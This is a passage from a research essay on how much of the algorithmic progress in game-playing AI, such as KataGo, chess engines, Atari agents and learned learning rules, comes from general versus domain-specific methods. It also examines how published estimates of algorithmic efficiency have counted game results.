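| Ownership and score targets | Domain-specific | 1.65 | 23% |
| Input features and pass rules | Domain-specific | 1.55 | 20% |

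The general factors multiply to 3.56 and the Go-specific ones to 2.56, for a combined factor of 9.1. By Wu's labels, about 57% of the measured gain is general and 43% is specific to Go.

Together, the general and Go-specific components account for a 9.1-fold gain, much less than the full 50-fold gain. On a log scale, the general components account for about 32% of the full gain and the Go-specific ones for 24%. The other 44%, a factor of about 5.5, is not classified as either.

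Part of the unlabelled gain probably comes from progressive network sizing, which Wu used but did not ablate. KataGo plays its early games with a small network while a larger one trains on the same data, and switches once the larger network predicts better. Leela Zero had already used the technique, and it contains no knowledge of Go. KataGo also differed from earlier programs in how it started games, how much old data it kept and how it reused earlier searches. Engineering differences between KataGo and ELF OpenGo may account for some of the rest. Because progressive sizing is general by design, some of the unlabelled gain is probably general too, but nobody has measured how much.

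### Why the six factors may not multiply

Removing one component at a time doesn't show how the components work together, so multiplying the resulting factors can give the wrong joint gain. Suppose training takes 100 units of compute with two methods and 300 with neither, a joint gain of 3. If either method alone reduces the compute to 150, removing one raises it from 100 to 150. Each method then has a factor of 1.5, and the product is 2.25, which is too low. If neither method helps without the other, as is nearly true of alpha-beta search and move ordering, removing one raises the compute to 300. Each then has a factor of 3, and the product is 9, which is far too high.

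Both patterns are plausible in KataGo. Playout cap randomization and the ownership target both give the network more information about results, so each may partly make up for the loss of the other. But KataGo forces playouts only on fully searched moves, so removing playout cap randomization also changes how often it forces them. The run without ownership and score targets in the 2019 version also lacked KataGo's preference for winning by more points, because the network no longer predicted the score.

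Removing a technique can also leave the program's other settings poorly tuned, because Wu had tuned them for the complete system. In the 2019 tests, removing playout cap randomization caused a very large loss, but keeping twice as much past data for training recovered part of it. A factor from such a test therefore includes some loss caused by the other settings, not just by the missing technique.

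The ranking of techniques can also differ between two-day runs and longer ones. In the 2019 tests, KataGo learned faster without global pooling at first and fell behind only later. Training on smaller boards as well as 19 × 19 sped up early learning slightly but left KataGo slightly weaker on the full board, by a margin that grew with time. A shorter or longer test could have changed the sizes of these effects and even which ones were gains.

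Wu suspects that 9.1 understates the combined effect, which is reasonable for a method like global pooling, whose benefit appears late. But Wu also warns in the 2019 version that playout cap randomization and the auxiliary targets might need to be changed or removed near the end of a long run. In that case, their factors would shrink while global pooling's grew. The split of 57% to 43% was measured on short runs, so applying it to the full training run is an extrapolation.

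### Is the ownership target a Go method?

Wu classes ownership and score prediction as domain-specific but concludes from it that, in general, a network learns to predict an outcome faster if it also predicts the outcome's parts. For example, a network that predicts whether deliveries will arrive on time could also be trained to predict the delay on each leg of the journey.

If the ownership and score targets count as general, only the input features and pass rules remain game-specific, and the game-specific share of the measured gain falls from 43% to about 20%. The drop comes entirely from describing those targets by their underlying idea instead of their content.

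The rule can fairly be called general, but the factor of 1.65 comes from Go, which suits it unusually well. The player with more points wins, so ownership of the 361 points on the board, together with White's compensation for moving second, determines the result almost exactly. Chess has no comparable breakdown, since a player can be far behind in pieces and still give checkmate. A forecaster who applies 1.65 to another task is therefore assuming that its outcomes divide into parts as neatly as they do in Go.

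The same doubt applies in milder form to the four methods that Wu called general.

### Fast and full searches in chess

Braun's chess study tried all four of these methods, along with several of KataGo's other ideas. The complete program trained from random play for two and a half days on a machine that cost $43.20 to rent. With 100,000 simulations per move, it reached a rating of 3,251 on a scale based on Stockfish 13 with fixed amounts of search.

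Playout cap randomization did not carry over. Braun tried 600 simulations on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the others. The cheap moves then took

$$\frac{0.75 \times 150}{0.25 \times 600 + 0.75 \times 150} = 42.9\%$$

of the nominal search, although the network did not use them as primary training targets. Braun went back to searching every recorded move equally.

One explanation is that the chess games were shorter. Braun's averaged about 104 moves, counting each side's moves separately, less than half as many as a long game of Go. Each result therefore took fewer moves to produce, and Braun adds that the results were often clearer and that the network was already learning to predict them. Playout cap randomization gives up some training moves to get more results, which is less worthwhile when results are not scarce.

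The settings were also less favourable than KataGo's, with 150 simulations instead of 100 on moves given a reduced search. For the same compute, this produces 2.3 times as many games as full search on every move, but 57% as many fully searched moves. KataGo's settings produce 2.7 times as many games and 67% as many fully searched moves. This difference, rather than chess itself, may explain some of the disappointing result.

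Mixing short and full searches also left the graphics processor underused. A graphics processor works efficiently when it evaluates many positions at once, and Braun's program collected these from hundreds of simultaneous games. Once the short searches had finished, only the full ones were left. In a test with 512 games, about 128 searches remained active, and they filled only 86 of the 320 places in a batch. Letting each search examine four positions at a time increased throughput by about 20%, but the search then had to choose each position without the results of the others still being evaluated. A developer running more simultaneous games might not have this problem.

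In another of Braun's experiments, a learned rule for stopping searches early skipped about 14% of the simulations but made the training cycle only about 3% faster. Self-play and training ran at the same time, so most of the search that the rule removed had not been delaying the cycle.

Searching less in endgames seems to have hurt Braun's program. KataGo searches less when both sides' evaluations show that the game is nearly decided, and gives those positions less weight in training. An earlier version of Braun's program also searched less in late endgames, though for a different reason, and excluded them from the main training data. It became bad at turning winning positions into wins. At the worst stage, 27–32% of games reached the maximum length without a result, and the program had to train on estimates from shallow searches instead of final results. Restoring full searches in endgames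 was one of several changes made before the problem went away, so the study does not isolate its effect.

Counting playout cap randomization as Go-specific because of the chess result would raise the specific share of KataGo's measured gain from 43% to about 57%. Evidence from a third game, Connect Four, counts against that label. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) added the method to Go-Exploit, a version of AlphaZero that starts many self-play games from stored positions instead of an empty board. Over 30 training runs, they tested it against a conventional search program that was given ten times as many search iterations. The method improved average results over the course of training. Forced playouts with target pruning also improved them, and a version that combined both with KataGo's technique of branching off from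 games to try other moves did better still.

A game of Connect Four lasts at most 42 moves, so if playout cap randomization can help there, short games alone do not explain why it failed in chess. Go-Exploit already produced more than twice as many results per training step as AlphaZero, so the method also helped when results were more plentiful than usual.

However, Trudeau and Bowling measured progress per training step, and each step followed a fixed number of new training positions, regardless of how much search produced them. If moves searched with fewer simulations add no training positions, as in KataGo, then the 600 and 100 setting uses 900 simulations for each recorded position instead of 600. A program can therefore learn faster per step without learning faster per unit of compute. The Connect Four result is good evidence that the method's gain in learning per example transfers,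 but it does not give a value of g.

### The ideas that Braun kept

Braun kept most of KataGo's other ideas, though mostly without testing how much strength each one added.

| Method from KataGo | Use in the chess program | Evidence for its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forced playouts and target pruning | Kept | No isolated strength gain |
| Global pooling | Kept in every second block | Seemed to speed up learning; no clear difference in final strength |
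| Auxiliary policy target | Kept | No long matched comparison |
| Progressive network sizing | Kept for the first increase in size | Worked repeatedly; no test at matched compute |
| Surprise-weighted sampling | Kept | No isolated strength gain |

Surprise-weighted sampling is a later addition to KataGo that was not among the six ablated components. It trains the network more often on positions where the search result differed greatly from the network's initial move prediction. Braun used it for 70% of the training examples and chose the rest uniformly, because a surprising result can also be due to chance in the search.

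Progressive sizing needed a change before it worked reliably. KataGo switches to the larger network based on predictive accuracy. Braun at first used a similar measure, training loss, and the program promoted a network about 270 Elo weaker than the one it replaced. The larger network had trained for longer on the same stored games, so it fitted them better without playing better. Braun then required a new network to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches against the current one. A later attempt to grow the network again brought no clear gain in strength.

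The two components that Wu called domain-specific could not work in chess unchanged. The chess network predicts how much longer the game will last rather than who will own each point, and its inputs include the pieces giving check, castling rights and the balance of material rather than liberties. A chess developer can copy the practice of adding such inputs but has to supply new ones.

These results are weaker evidence about transfer than a list of retained methods might suggest. Braun warns that most of the component experiments used a single run, a short continuation of training or a fixed set of stored games, and that the final rating is for the whole system. The global pooling result is only an observation, because the comparison data are no longer available. The study therefore gives no factor to compare with KataGo's 1.60 or 1.37.

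### The range of possible answers

The table gives the Go-specific share under different labels. The last two columns cover the full fiftyfold gain, the first with all of the unlabelled part counted as general and the second with all of it counted as Go-specific.

| Labels | Measured gain (9.1) | Full gain, rest general | Full gain, rest specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Wu assigned them | 43% | 24% | 68% |
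| Ownership and score targets general | 20% | 11% | 55% |
| Playout cap randomization specific | 57% | 32% | 76% |
| Both changes | 34% | 19% | 63% |

How the unlabelled part is classified changes the answer by 44 percentage points in every row, more than any change of labels does. The top of the range is unlikely because it requires counting progressive network sizing as specific to Go. Two further experiments on KataGo would narrow the range more than new arguments about what counts as general. The first would remove all six components at once to test whether their joint gain is really 9.1. The second would ablate progressive sizing to measure the effect of the largest known method in the unlabelled part.

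## Testing one algorithm on many games

Braun tried KataGo's ideas in one other game and adjusted several of them to make them work. Researchers can run a stricter test with a suite of games. They design the algorithm using only some of the games, then run it unchanged, with the same settings, on all of them. A gain that depends on knowledge of one game should then appear only in that game. In principle, a suite can provide values of g(m, d, s) for many games, although researchers usually report scores after a fixed amount of play instead.

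The settings have to stay fixed because tuning them for each game adds knowledge of that game. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, compare algorithms under a single setting for this reason. On 28 simulated control tasks, they tested two kinds of random noise that make a program try new actions. Noise whose successive values are correlated did no better than plain noise.

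### The Atari suite

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the best-known suite of test games, drawn from the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. A program typically sees the screen, chooses among 18 joystick actions and receives the change in score as its reward. Other people had designed the games for human players, so researchers could not have shaped them to suit their own methods.

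Bellemare and colleagues tuned their learning methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others. One method was designed to detect and classify the objects on the screen. It achieved 76% and 63% of the best method's score on two of the training games, but only 42%, 27% and 2% on three of the unseen games.

Later researchers often dropped this precaution. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that some chose their settings using the whole suite, and others tuned them separately for each game.

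### What the Atari conventions assume

DQN, which reached human level on many Atari games in 2015, popularised several conventions that later programs copied.

- **Reward clipping** turns every reward above 1 into 1 and every reward below −1 into −1. One learning rate can then suit games with very different scores, but the program can't distinguish 1 point from 1,000. Clipping assumes that scoring often is a good substitute for scoring highly.
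- **Repeated actions** hold each choice for four frames. At 60 frames a second, this assumes that 15 decisions a second are enough. It also saves compute, because the network runs only once every four frames.
- **Stacked frames** give the network the last four images it received, so that it can see which way things are moving. This assumes that nothing older matters. Programs also shrink the images and remove the colour.
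- **Life-loss termination** treats a lost life as the end of the game during training. It assumes that the game has lives and that losing one is always a disaster.

Most programs also use a fixed discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Using the same γ for the whole suite amounts to assuming that all the games require about the same amount of foresight.

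None of these conventions is specific to one game, but together they reflect a good deal of knowledge about Atari games. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) shows that DQN's scores can change greatly with the number of repeated or stacked frames and with the life-loss rule. Two popular software libraries apply the life-loss rule by default and two others don't, so researchers who report Atari results for the same algorithm may have trained it on different tasks.

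### Replacing the conventions

In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues built a program that ignored the number of lives left and replaced the conventions with components that adapt during training. They then restored one convention at a time and compared the versions on 57 Atari games, with eight training runs per game.

Their replacement for clipping tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the program's returns (the total rewards it collects). The network predicts a rescaled value n, and the program recovers the real value as

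$$v = \mu + \sigma n$$

When μ or σ changes, the program adjusts the network's last layer so that v stays the same. To adapt the discount γ, the program updates its network, checks the result against new experience without discounting, and moves γ in the direction that would have improved the update. With the resulting discounts, the program looked about 1,000 steps ahead in some games and far fewer in others.

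| Convention | Adaptive replacement | Replacement compared with convention | Result with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped rewards | Rescaled returns | Clearly worse | Very poor |
| Fixed discount | Learned discount | Slightly better | Very poor |
| Four repeats per action | The program chooses up to six | Almost as good | Competitive for 100 million frames, then levelled off |
| Small grey images in stacks | Full-colour images and a network with memory | Better | Not tested |

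Hessel and colleagues then applied two programs to 28 continuous control tasks, which involve controlling simulated physical systems. One program used all the adaptive components and the other used the usual Atari conventions. They did not retune either program and changed only what the new tasks required, such as removing the image-processing layers. The adaptive program did much better on average. It also outperformed an earlier program tuned for these tasks overall, although the earlier program did better on a few of them.

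Clipping rewards, the one convention with a clear advantage on Atari, can't have harmed the second program, because rewards in the control tasks already lay between 0 and 1. The harm must have come from other conventions or from the lack of adaptive rescaling. The experiment can't separate these causes because it changed them all together. The adaptive program also kept some settings tuned on Atari, including its learning rate.

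### One configuration for over 150 tasks

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict what will happen in its environment. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 uses its predictions to imagine future steps, but it does so only in training. It practises on imagined sequences of 16 steps and then acts without looking ahead.

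Instead of clipping large numbers, DreamerV3 compresses them:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

DreamerV3 compresses rewards logarithmically, so a reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.91, and the two remain distinct. It also scales down large returns, using the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. Hafner and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and other main settings in eight domains.

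| Domain | Tasks | Training budget | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 200 million frames | Better than MuZero |
| ProcGen (games with random levels) | 16 | 50 million frames | Better than tuned specialists |
| DMLab (three-dimensional worlds) | 30 | 100 million frames | Better than specialists with ten times the data |
| Atari100k (very little play) | 26 | 400,000 frames | Better than all but EfficientZero, which trained under different conditions |
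| Robot control from body sensors | 20 | 1 million steps | Equal to the best |
| Robot control from images | 20 | 1 million steps | Best |
| BSuite (tests of specific abilities) | 23 | Set by the benchmark | Best |
| Minecraft | 1 | 100 million steps | Found diamonds in all ten training runs |

The results show that one configuration can work well in many domains, but they are weaker evidence of how it would do in a new one, because Hafner and colleagues designed it with several of these domains in mind. For example, they rejected other ways of scaling returns because they couldn't find settings that were stable across domains. The best test of transfer is Minecraft, where they used the default settings because tuning would have taken too long. But they made the task easier by speeding up block breaking and providing ready-made crafting commands.

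One important setting, the replay ratio, did vary between benchmarks. It determines how much a program trains on each step of experience. With a higher ratio, a program learns more from the same experience but uses more compute, so the tenfold saving in data on DMLab is not a tenfold algorithmic gain.

The Minecraft result doesn't give an estimate of algorithmic progress either. DreamerV3 and an earlier program called VPT both trained for nine days, DreamerV3 on one graphics processor and VPT on 720. But VPT learned from recordings of human play and controlled the game with a keyboard and mouse, so the two programs did not perform the same task.

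Hafner and colleagues also removed components of DreamerV3 one at a time on 14 tasks. Each robustness technique helped on average, but the same technique could be critical on some tasks and make no difference on others. A component's benefit depends heavily on the task, even in a program built for generality.

### A learning rule discovered by machine

Researchers usually write the rule by which a program learns from experience. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for another *Nature* paper, describe how they had a computer discover one:

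1. Many programs learn to play, each in its own environment. A shared neural network, the meta-network, reads their actions, rewards and predictions and sets the targets for their training.
2. The system measures how well the programs perform after these updates.
3. It calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance, and makes that change.
4. After many repetitions, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new programs from scratch.

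The finished rule specifies how to learn and contains no strategy for any game. Oh and colleagues discovered one version, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games and tested it on ProcGen and DMLab, which were not used in its discovery. They then added those 46 environments to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three other games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that adding more varied environments improved them. This is a stronger test than DreamerV3's in one respect, because the researchers held back whole suites.

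Discovery itself takes a lot of compute. According to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, Disco57 took about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best version, and the discovery of Disco103 occupied 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours. If discovery costs D and people use the rule n times, the gain per use is

$$g = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}} + D/n}$$

Suppose a rule halves the compute needed for a training run from 100 units to 50, but takes 1,000 units to discover. Let g be the total compute needed without the rule divided by the total needed with it, including discovery. Then g is 0.67 after 10 uses, 1 after 20, and 1.96 after 1,000. A rule that works in many domains spreads the compute used to discover it over more uses.

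Follow-up studies in 2026 found that Disco103's advantage depends on the conditions. Gaspard compared it with DQN on six tasks, using small networks and 4 million training steps. In the Atari games, the programs read the console's memory instead of the screen.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
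| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN scored higher on four of the six, including two Atari games from the set on which Oh and colleagues had discovered the rule. The inputs, networks and length of training were different this time, so the results show that a rule can fail to carry over to new conditions within the same game. They don't contradict the *Nature* paper, which used much larger networks and longer training.

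*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared a Disco learning rule with two other learning systems in 240 short training runs on Breakout and Freeway. Their ranking depended on the game and the size of the rewards. The systems also differed in their networks and training schedules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rules.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports a more favourable result from testing Disco103 on tasks with several cooperating programs. Tuning the learning rate and the amount of random exploration barely improved its performance over the default settings. The same tuning seemed to help MAPPO, a standard human-designed method, considerably more, although one of MAPPO's two gains was statistically uncertain. A method that needs little retuning takes less work to use in a new domain.

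### Tuning to a suite

Even if no researcher tunes a program to one game, a field can tune its methods to a suite of games. Researchers publish what raises the average score and drop what doesn't, and over the years their methods come to fit whatever the games have in common. The methods then contain knowledge about a family of games rather than a single one. Soemers and colleagues built in this kind of knowledge deliberately when they extended Go's board patterns to other games, which they could do because nearly all the games they cared about have pieces on connected positions.

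An extreme case is an algorithm called the Brute, which memorised action sequences that scored well. This worked because the original Atari suite had no randomness, so the same actions always led to the same result. In one evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then added a 25% chance at every step that the game would repeat the previous action. The Brute's score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

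Holding back some Atari games would not have revealed that the Brute was exploiting a weakness in the games, because they all had the same one. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes a similar problem with language-model agents, whose gains on held-out problems can come from an artefact shared with the training problems.

A large number of games also gives less protection than it seems to. *Atari-5* (2022) found that scores on just five well-chosen games largely reproduce the ranking of algorithms on the full suite. If a method's results on any two games have correlation ρ, then the average over n games is only as informative as

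$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. With ρ = 0.2, a suite of 57 games is worth about 4.7 tests, and 500 such games would still be worth fewer than five. A second suite with different characteristics can add more than hundreds of extra Atari games.

### Do Atari gains carry over?

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms on 118 environments in four suites and found a "striking lack of positive transfer between benchmarks". DreamerV3 did best on Atari, but on the Gym suite of simulated walking and running it did worse than TD3, a much simpler method from 2018. On another control suite, it failed to learn the tasks with a simulated dog or humanoid at all. Hafner and colleagues had reported much better results for DreamerV3 in robot control, but they used 20 tasks, while Fujimoto and colleagues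 used 28. The choice of tasks within a suite can therefore affect how general an algorithm appears.

Fujimoto and colleagues also removed or simplified components of their own program, MR.Q, and tested the effect in all four suites. The table shows the resulting changes in score. One point equals TD3's score in Gym, the maximum reward in the two control suites, and human performance in Atari, so the numbers can be compared within a column but not across a row.

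| Component removed or simplified | Gym | Control from sensors | Control from images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning features by predicting what happens next | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
| Using rewards from several steps, not one | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.70 |
| Predicting rewards as categories, not as a single number | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.79 |
| Predicting several steps ahead, not one | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |

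Learning features by prediction, the first component, helped in every suite. Predicting rewards as categories, the third, seems to have helped as much on Atari, but it helped only a little in the control suites and may have done harm in Gym. Categories are useful when rewards vary greatly in size, as they do across Atari games. A forecaster who had only the Atari results would overestimate how well the third component works elsewhere.

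Only some Atari gains carry over, so the average improvement on Atari mixes those that do with those that don't. These gains are still differences in score, not values of g.

### How to read a held-out result

The strength of a held-out test depends on how much the held-out tasks differ from the training tasks. Gaspard discovered a new learning rule using 16 artificial games defined by random neural networks. On four unseen games from the same generator, the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the six tasks designed by people, it always beat random play but never matched DQN. On LunarLander, for example, it scored 47 and DQN scored 188. Testing only on the generated games would have made the rule look almost as good as DQN.

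Failure on a new suite of games is harder to interpret than success, because the method may not help there or may just need a different learning rate. The compute used to find the right settings also matters for an efficiency estimate. If a method cuts training from 100 units of compute to 25 but needs 20 full trial runs in each new domain, the first successful program takes at least 500 units. The method saves compute overall only if developers then train many more programs with the same settings.

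Held-out tasks also lose their value as researchers see the results and change their designs. The same can happen when AI systems design the learning algorithms. One prompt in *DiscoGen* (2026) describes the test games as hidden but gives the best score so far on one of them, Asterix, along with the training scores that accompanied it, so an AI system that follows the prompt is no longer designing for an unseen game.

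Even a new suite usually has much in common with the old ones. In Atari, Minecraft and simulated robotics, a program can practise millions of times, start again after every failure and receive a reward that a computer calculates. A method that depends on these conditions could pass every held-out test of this kind and still not improve machine translation.

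## How published estimates have counted game results

Researchers who estimate algorithmic progress have seldom had ablations or held-out tests to show which part of a game result came from general-purpose methods, and most have used the whole gain. The importance of the part that came from game-specific tricks depends on what they used the result for.

### Software as the remainder

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) studied fields where improvement was easy to measure to learn how quickly AI might improve once it could work on its own algorithms. Chess and Go together made up one of the six domains. The others were SAT solving (finding values that make a logical formula true), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Grace concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large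 as those from better hardware.

Chess programs gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone of handicap a year over three. Grace estimated how much of each gain came from faster hardware and attributed the rest, about half in both games, to software.

The evidence on how much faster hardware adds to chess ratings was very noisy. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson ran matches between versions of the chess program Belle that differed only in speed. Each extra level of search added about 200 Elo up to a rating of 2,000, and less above it. Grace cites an estimate that an extra level takes six times the speed, which implies about 77 Elo per doubling. Chess programmers on internet forums used 60. Grace's own calculation, from a Swedish rating list that changed its hardware in 2008, gave only 0 to 30 Elo per doubling of processor speed.

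The table applies these figures to a program that gains 50 Elo a year, assuming that hardware speed doubles every two years.

| Elo per doubling of speed | Hardware, Elo per year | Software, Elo per year | Software gain as a yearly efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 39 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 15 | 35 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 7.1 |

A lower value for hardware raises the software estimate in two ways, because software is credited with more of the Elo and each point of Elo is equivalent to more compute. "About half" is therefore a loose summary of the data and is consistent with very different efficiency gains.

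The remainder also includes every kind of software improvement. A better rule for scoring pawn structure and a better search algorithm both raise it, and subtracting hardware can't separate them. If software contributes a similar share of progress in unrelated fields such as SAT solving and factoring, the pace of progress in chess is less likely to be peculiar to chess. But a similar share wouldn't show that the fields used any of the same methods, since a faster way to factor numbers doesn't improve a chess program.

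Grace also warned that fields with good measurements may improve faster than others, partly because developers aim at what they can measure, and advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic. Games, which have ratings and tournaments, are clearly one of these well-measured fields.

### Should opening books and endgame tables count?

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a forum post from 2021, proposes a more careful measurement. It offers up to $10,000 for an experiment comparing an engine from the 1990s with a modern one in two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old engine needs to match it.

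Suppose the new engine could match the old engine's play with 1% of the old computer's power, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new computer's power to match the new engine. The gain is 100-fold at the old level of play and 10,000-fold at the new one. The difference reflects how well the newer software suits bigger machines, which only its developers had reason to work on.

The post also proposes leaving out opening books (stored lists of good early moves), endgame tables and heuristics that a computer learned from huge numbers of games, if producing them took more compute than the old engine's developers could have afforded. Counting them as software would overstate what human research had achieved, because some of the improvement came from computation done in advance on big computers.

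This rule sorts methods by how much computation they need, not by how narrow they are. It would keep handwritten rules for king safety and a small endgame table that a 1990s computer could have built, although both are specific to chess. It would exclude an NNUE network trained on billions of positions, although the network's design also works in other games. An experimenter who followed the rule would get a better estimate of the return to human effort, but not an estimate of G_general.

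One participant replied that opening books and endgame tables usually have little effect and that the experiment could ignore them. Excluding learned heuristics matters more, since by 2023 Stockfish's neural-network evaluation, NNUE, was about 250 Elo stronger than its handwritten one. The participants settled on a version of Stockfish from before it adopted NNUE.

The same participant estimated that software accounts for about 70% of recent progress, based on 700 Elo that Stockfish gained over eight years at constant compute and 375 Elo from hardware. The arithmetic is shaky because the participant also put the growth in compute at 400-fold and the gain from each doubling at 70 Elo, which together imply about 600 Elo from hardware and a software share of 54%. Another participant pointed out that matches between versions of one engine exaggerate its progress.

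A more basic objection was that chess engines had improved through narrow tricks, such as efficient ways to store positions, so their history is weak evidence about AI. The reply was that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks". If doubling the research effort doubles performance in several unrelated fields, that is some evidence about the effect of doubling it in another.

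This reply treats chess as evidence of how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Even a trick that works only in chess is legitimate data for that purpose, because only the pattern of returns has to be similar in AI. The methods themselves would have to transfer if a forecaster were multiplying AI's compute by a gain from chess.

### Go and Dota in Hernandez and Brown's estimate

Hernandez and Brown wanted the efficiency of AI training itself. Their table of gains put two games beside image recognition and translation.

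| Task | Old and new systems | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 44 | 7 years | 16 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8* | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5* | 2 months | 25 days |

Hernandez and Brown marked both game results with an asterisk because they covered short periods and came mainly from single research groups rather than a large scientific community. They warned that such rates belong to a different regime from those in vision and translation. If the Dota rate continued for a year, it would imply a gain of about 25,000-fold.

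They calculated the Go figure as

$$4.4 \times \frac{700{,}000}{390{,}000} \approx 8$$

The 4.4 is an earlier OpenAI estimate of how many times less compute AlphaZero's full training run took than AlphaGo Zero's. The fraction adjusts for AlphaZero having matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. DeepMind had trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero, and the calculation is valid only if both numbers refer to the same one.

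The step count comes from a comparison with the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, which had 20 residual blocks and trained for three days. Silver and colleagues plotted AlphaZero's progress in Go against that version. They noted that AlphaGo Zero eventually trained for far longer and that they had not reproduced the longer run.

The 4.4 probably comes from the larger one. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* does not identify the run, but it puts AlexNet at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day) and reports growth of 300,000 times. That implies roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. One can compare this figure with the two runs by counting operations. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* assumes an average of 211 moves per game and quotes DeepMind's figure of 29 million games for the longer run. With 1,600 simulations per move and one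 network evaluation per simulation, the totals are:

| AlphaGo Zero run | Games | Operations per evaluation | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days, 20 blocks | 4.9 million | 17 billion | 330 petaflop/s-days |
| 40 days, 40 blocks | 29 million | 34 billion | 3,900 petaflop/s-days |

OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Its estimate is about five times the total for the three-day run but within a factor of 2.3 of the total for the 40-day run.

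If so, Hernandez and Brown compared the compute used to train the 40-day program with the compute AlphaZero had used by the time it matched the three-day program. The 40-day run used about twelve times as much compute as the three-day run, so the corrected gain is 8 / 12, or about 0.7, which means AlphaZero would have needed somewhat more compute than the program it matched.

The result is different when measured in chip time. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that the three-day run used 6,380 of Google's AI chips, or about 459,000 chip-hours. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 chips and reached 165,000 steps in eight hours, so 390,000 steps would have taken about 19 hours and 95,000 chip-hours. That is a nearly fivefold reduction, but some of it may come from better engineering, because chip-hours also depend on how busy a program keeps its chips. The public evidence is compatible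 with anything from no gain to a gain of about five times, and a factor of 8 is probably too high.

If there was a gain, it did not come from added knowledge of Go, because AlphaZero was the less specialised program and used the same search settings in all three games.

The Dota figure has a different problem, which is that it includes compute spent adapting to a changing game. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, trained for ten months while the game's publisher released balance changes about every two weeks. The developers also altered the network along the way and carried over what it had learned. For the rerun, they trained the final design from scratch on the final version of the game and reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that some of the original compute went to adapting to the game's changes but could not say how much.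 If that adaptation doubled the compute, the algorithmic gain would be a factor of 2.5 rather than five.

Neither game figure enters their estimate of effective compute. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by the gain in image recognition up to 2018:

$$300{,}000 \times 25 = 7{,}500{,}000$$

Go is included in the other factor, the 300,000-fold growth in physical compute, which ends with AlphaGo Zero. The estimate therefore combines a Go program's physical compute with the efficiency gain of image classifiers. It describes that program's effective compute only if methods for learning Go had also become 25 times more efficient since 2012, which nobody had measured.

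Hernandez and Brown thought the figure of 25 was probably too low for AI as a whole, partly because short-term progress in Go and Dota had been faster. They accepted that domain-specific progress could make the figure too high, but believed that leaving out new capabilities mattered more, since these might represent a gain of 100 or more. Without the Go figure, their case depends more on translation, where a 61-fold gain in three years is still good evidence that image recognition was not exceptional.

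### What Stockfish suggests about returns to research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used chess for the purpose suggested in the forum discussion. They estimated how much further research effort improves software, using a growth equation from economics:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

A is software efficiency and I is the research input. The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency. A larger λ means extra effort speeds up progress more. A larger β means further improvements are harder to find once the software is good. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of cumulative research input.

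The value r = 1 matters in a scenario where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. More efficient AI then means more AI researchers, so I is proportional to A. If I = cA, the equation becomes

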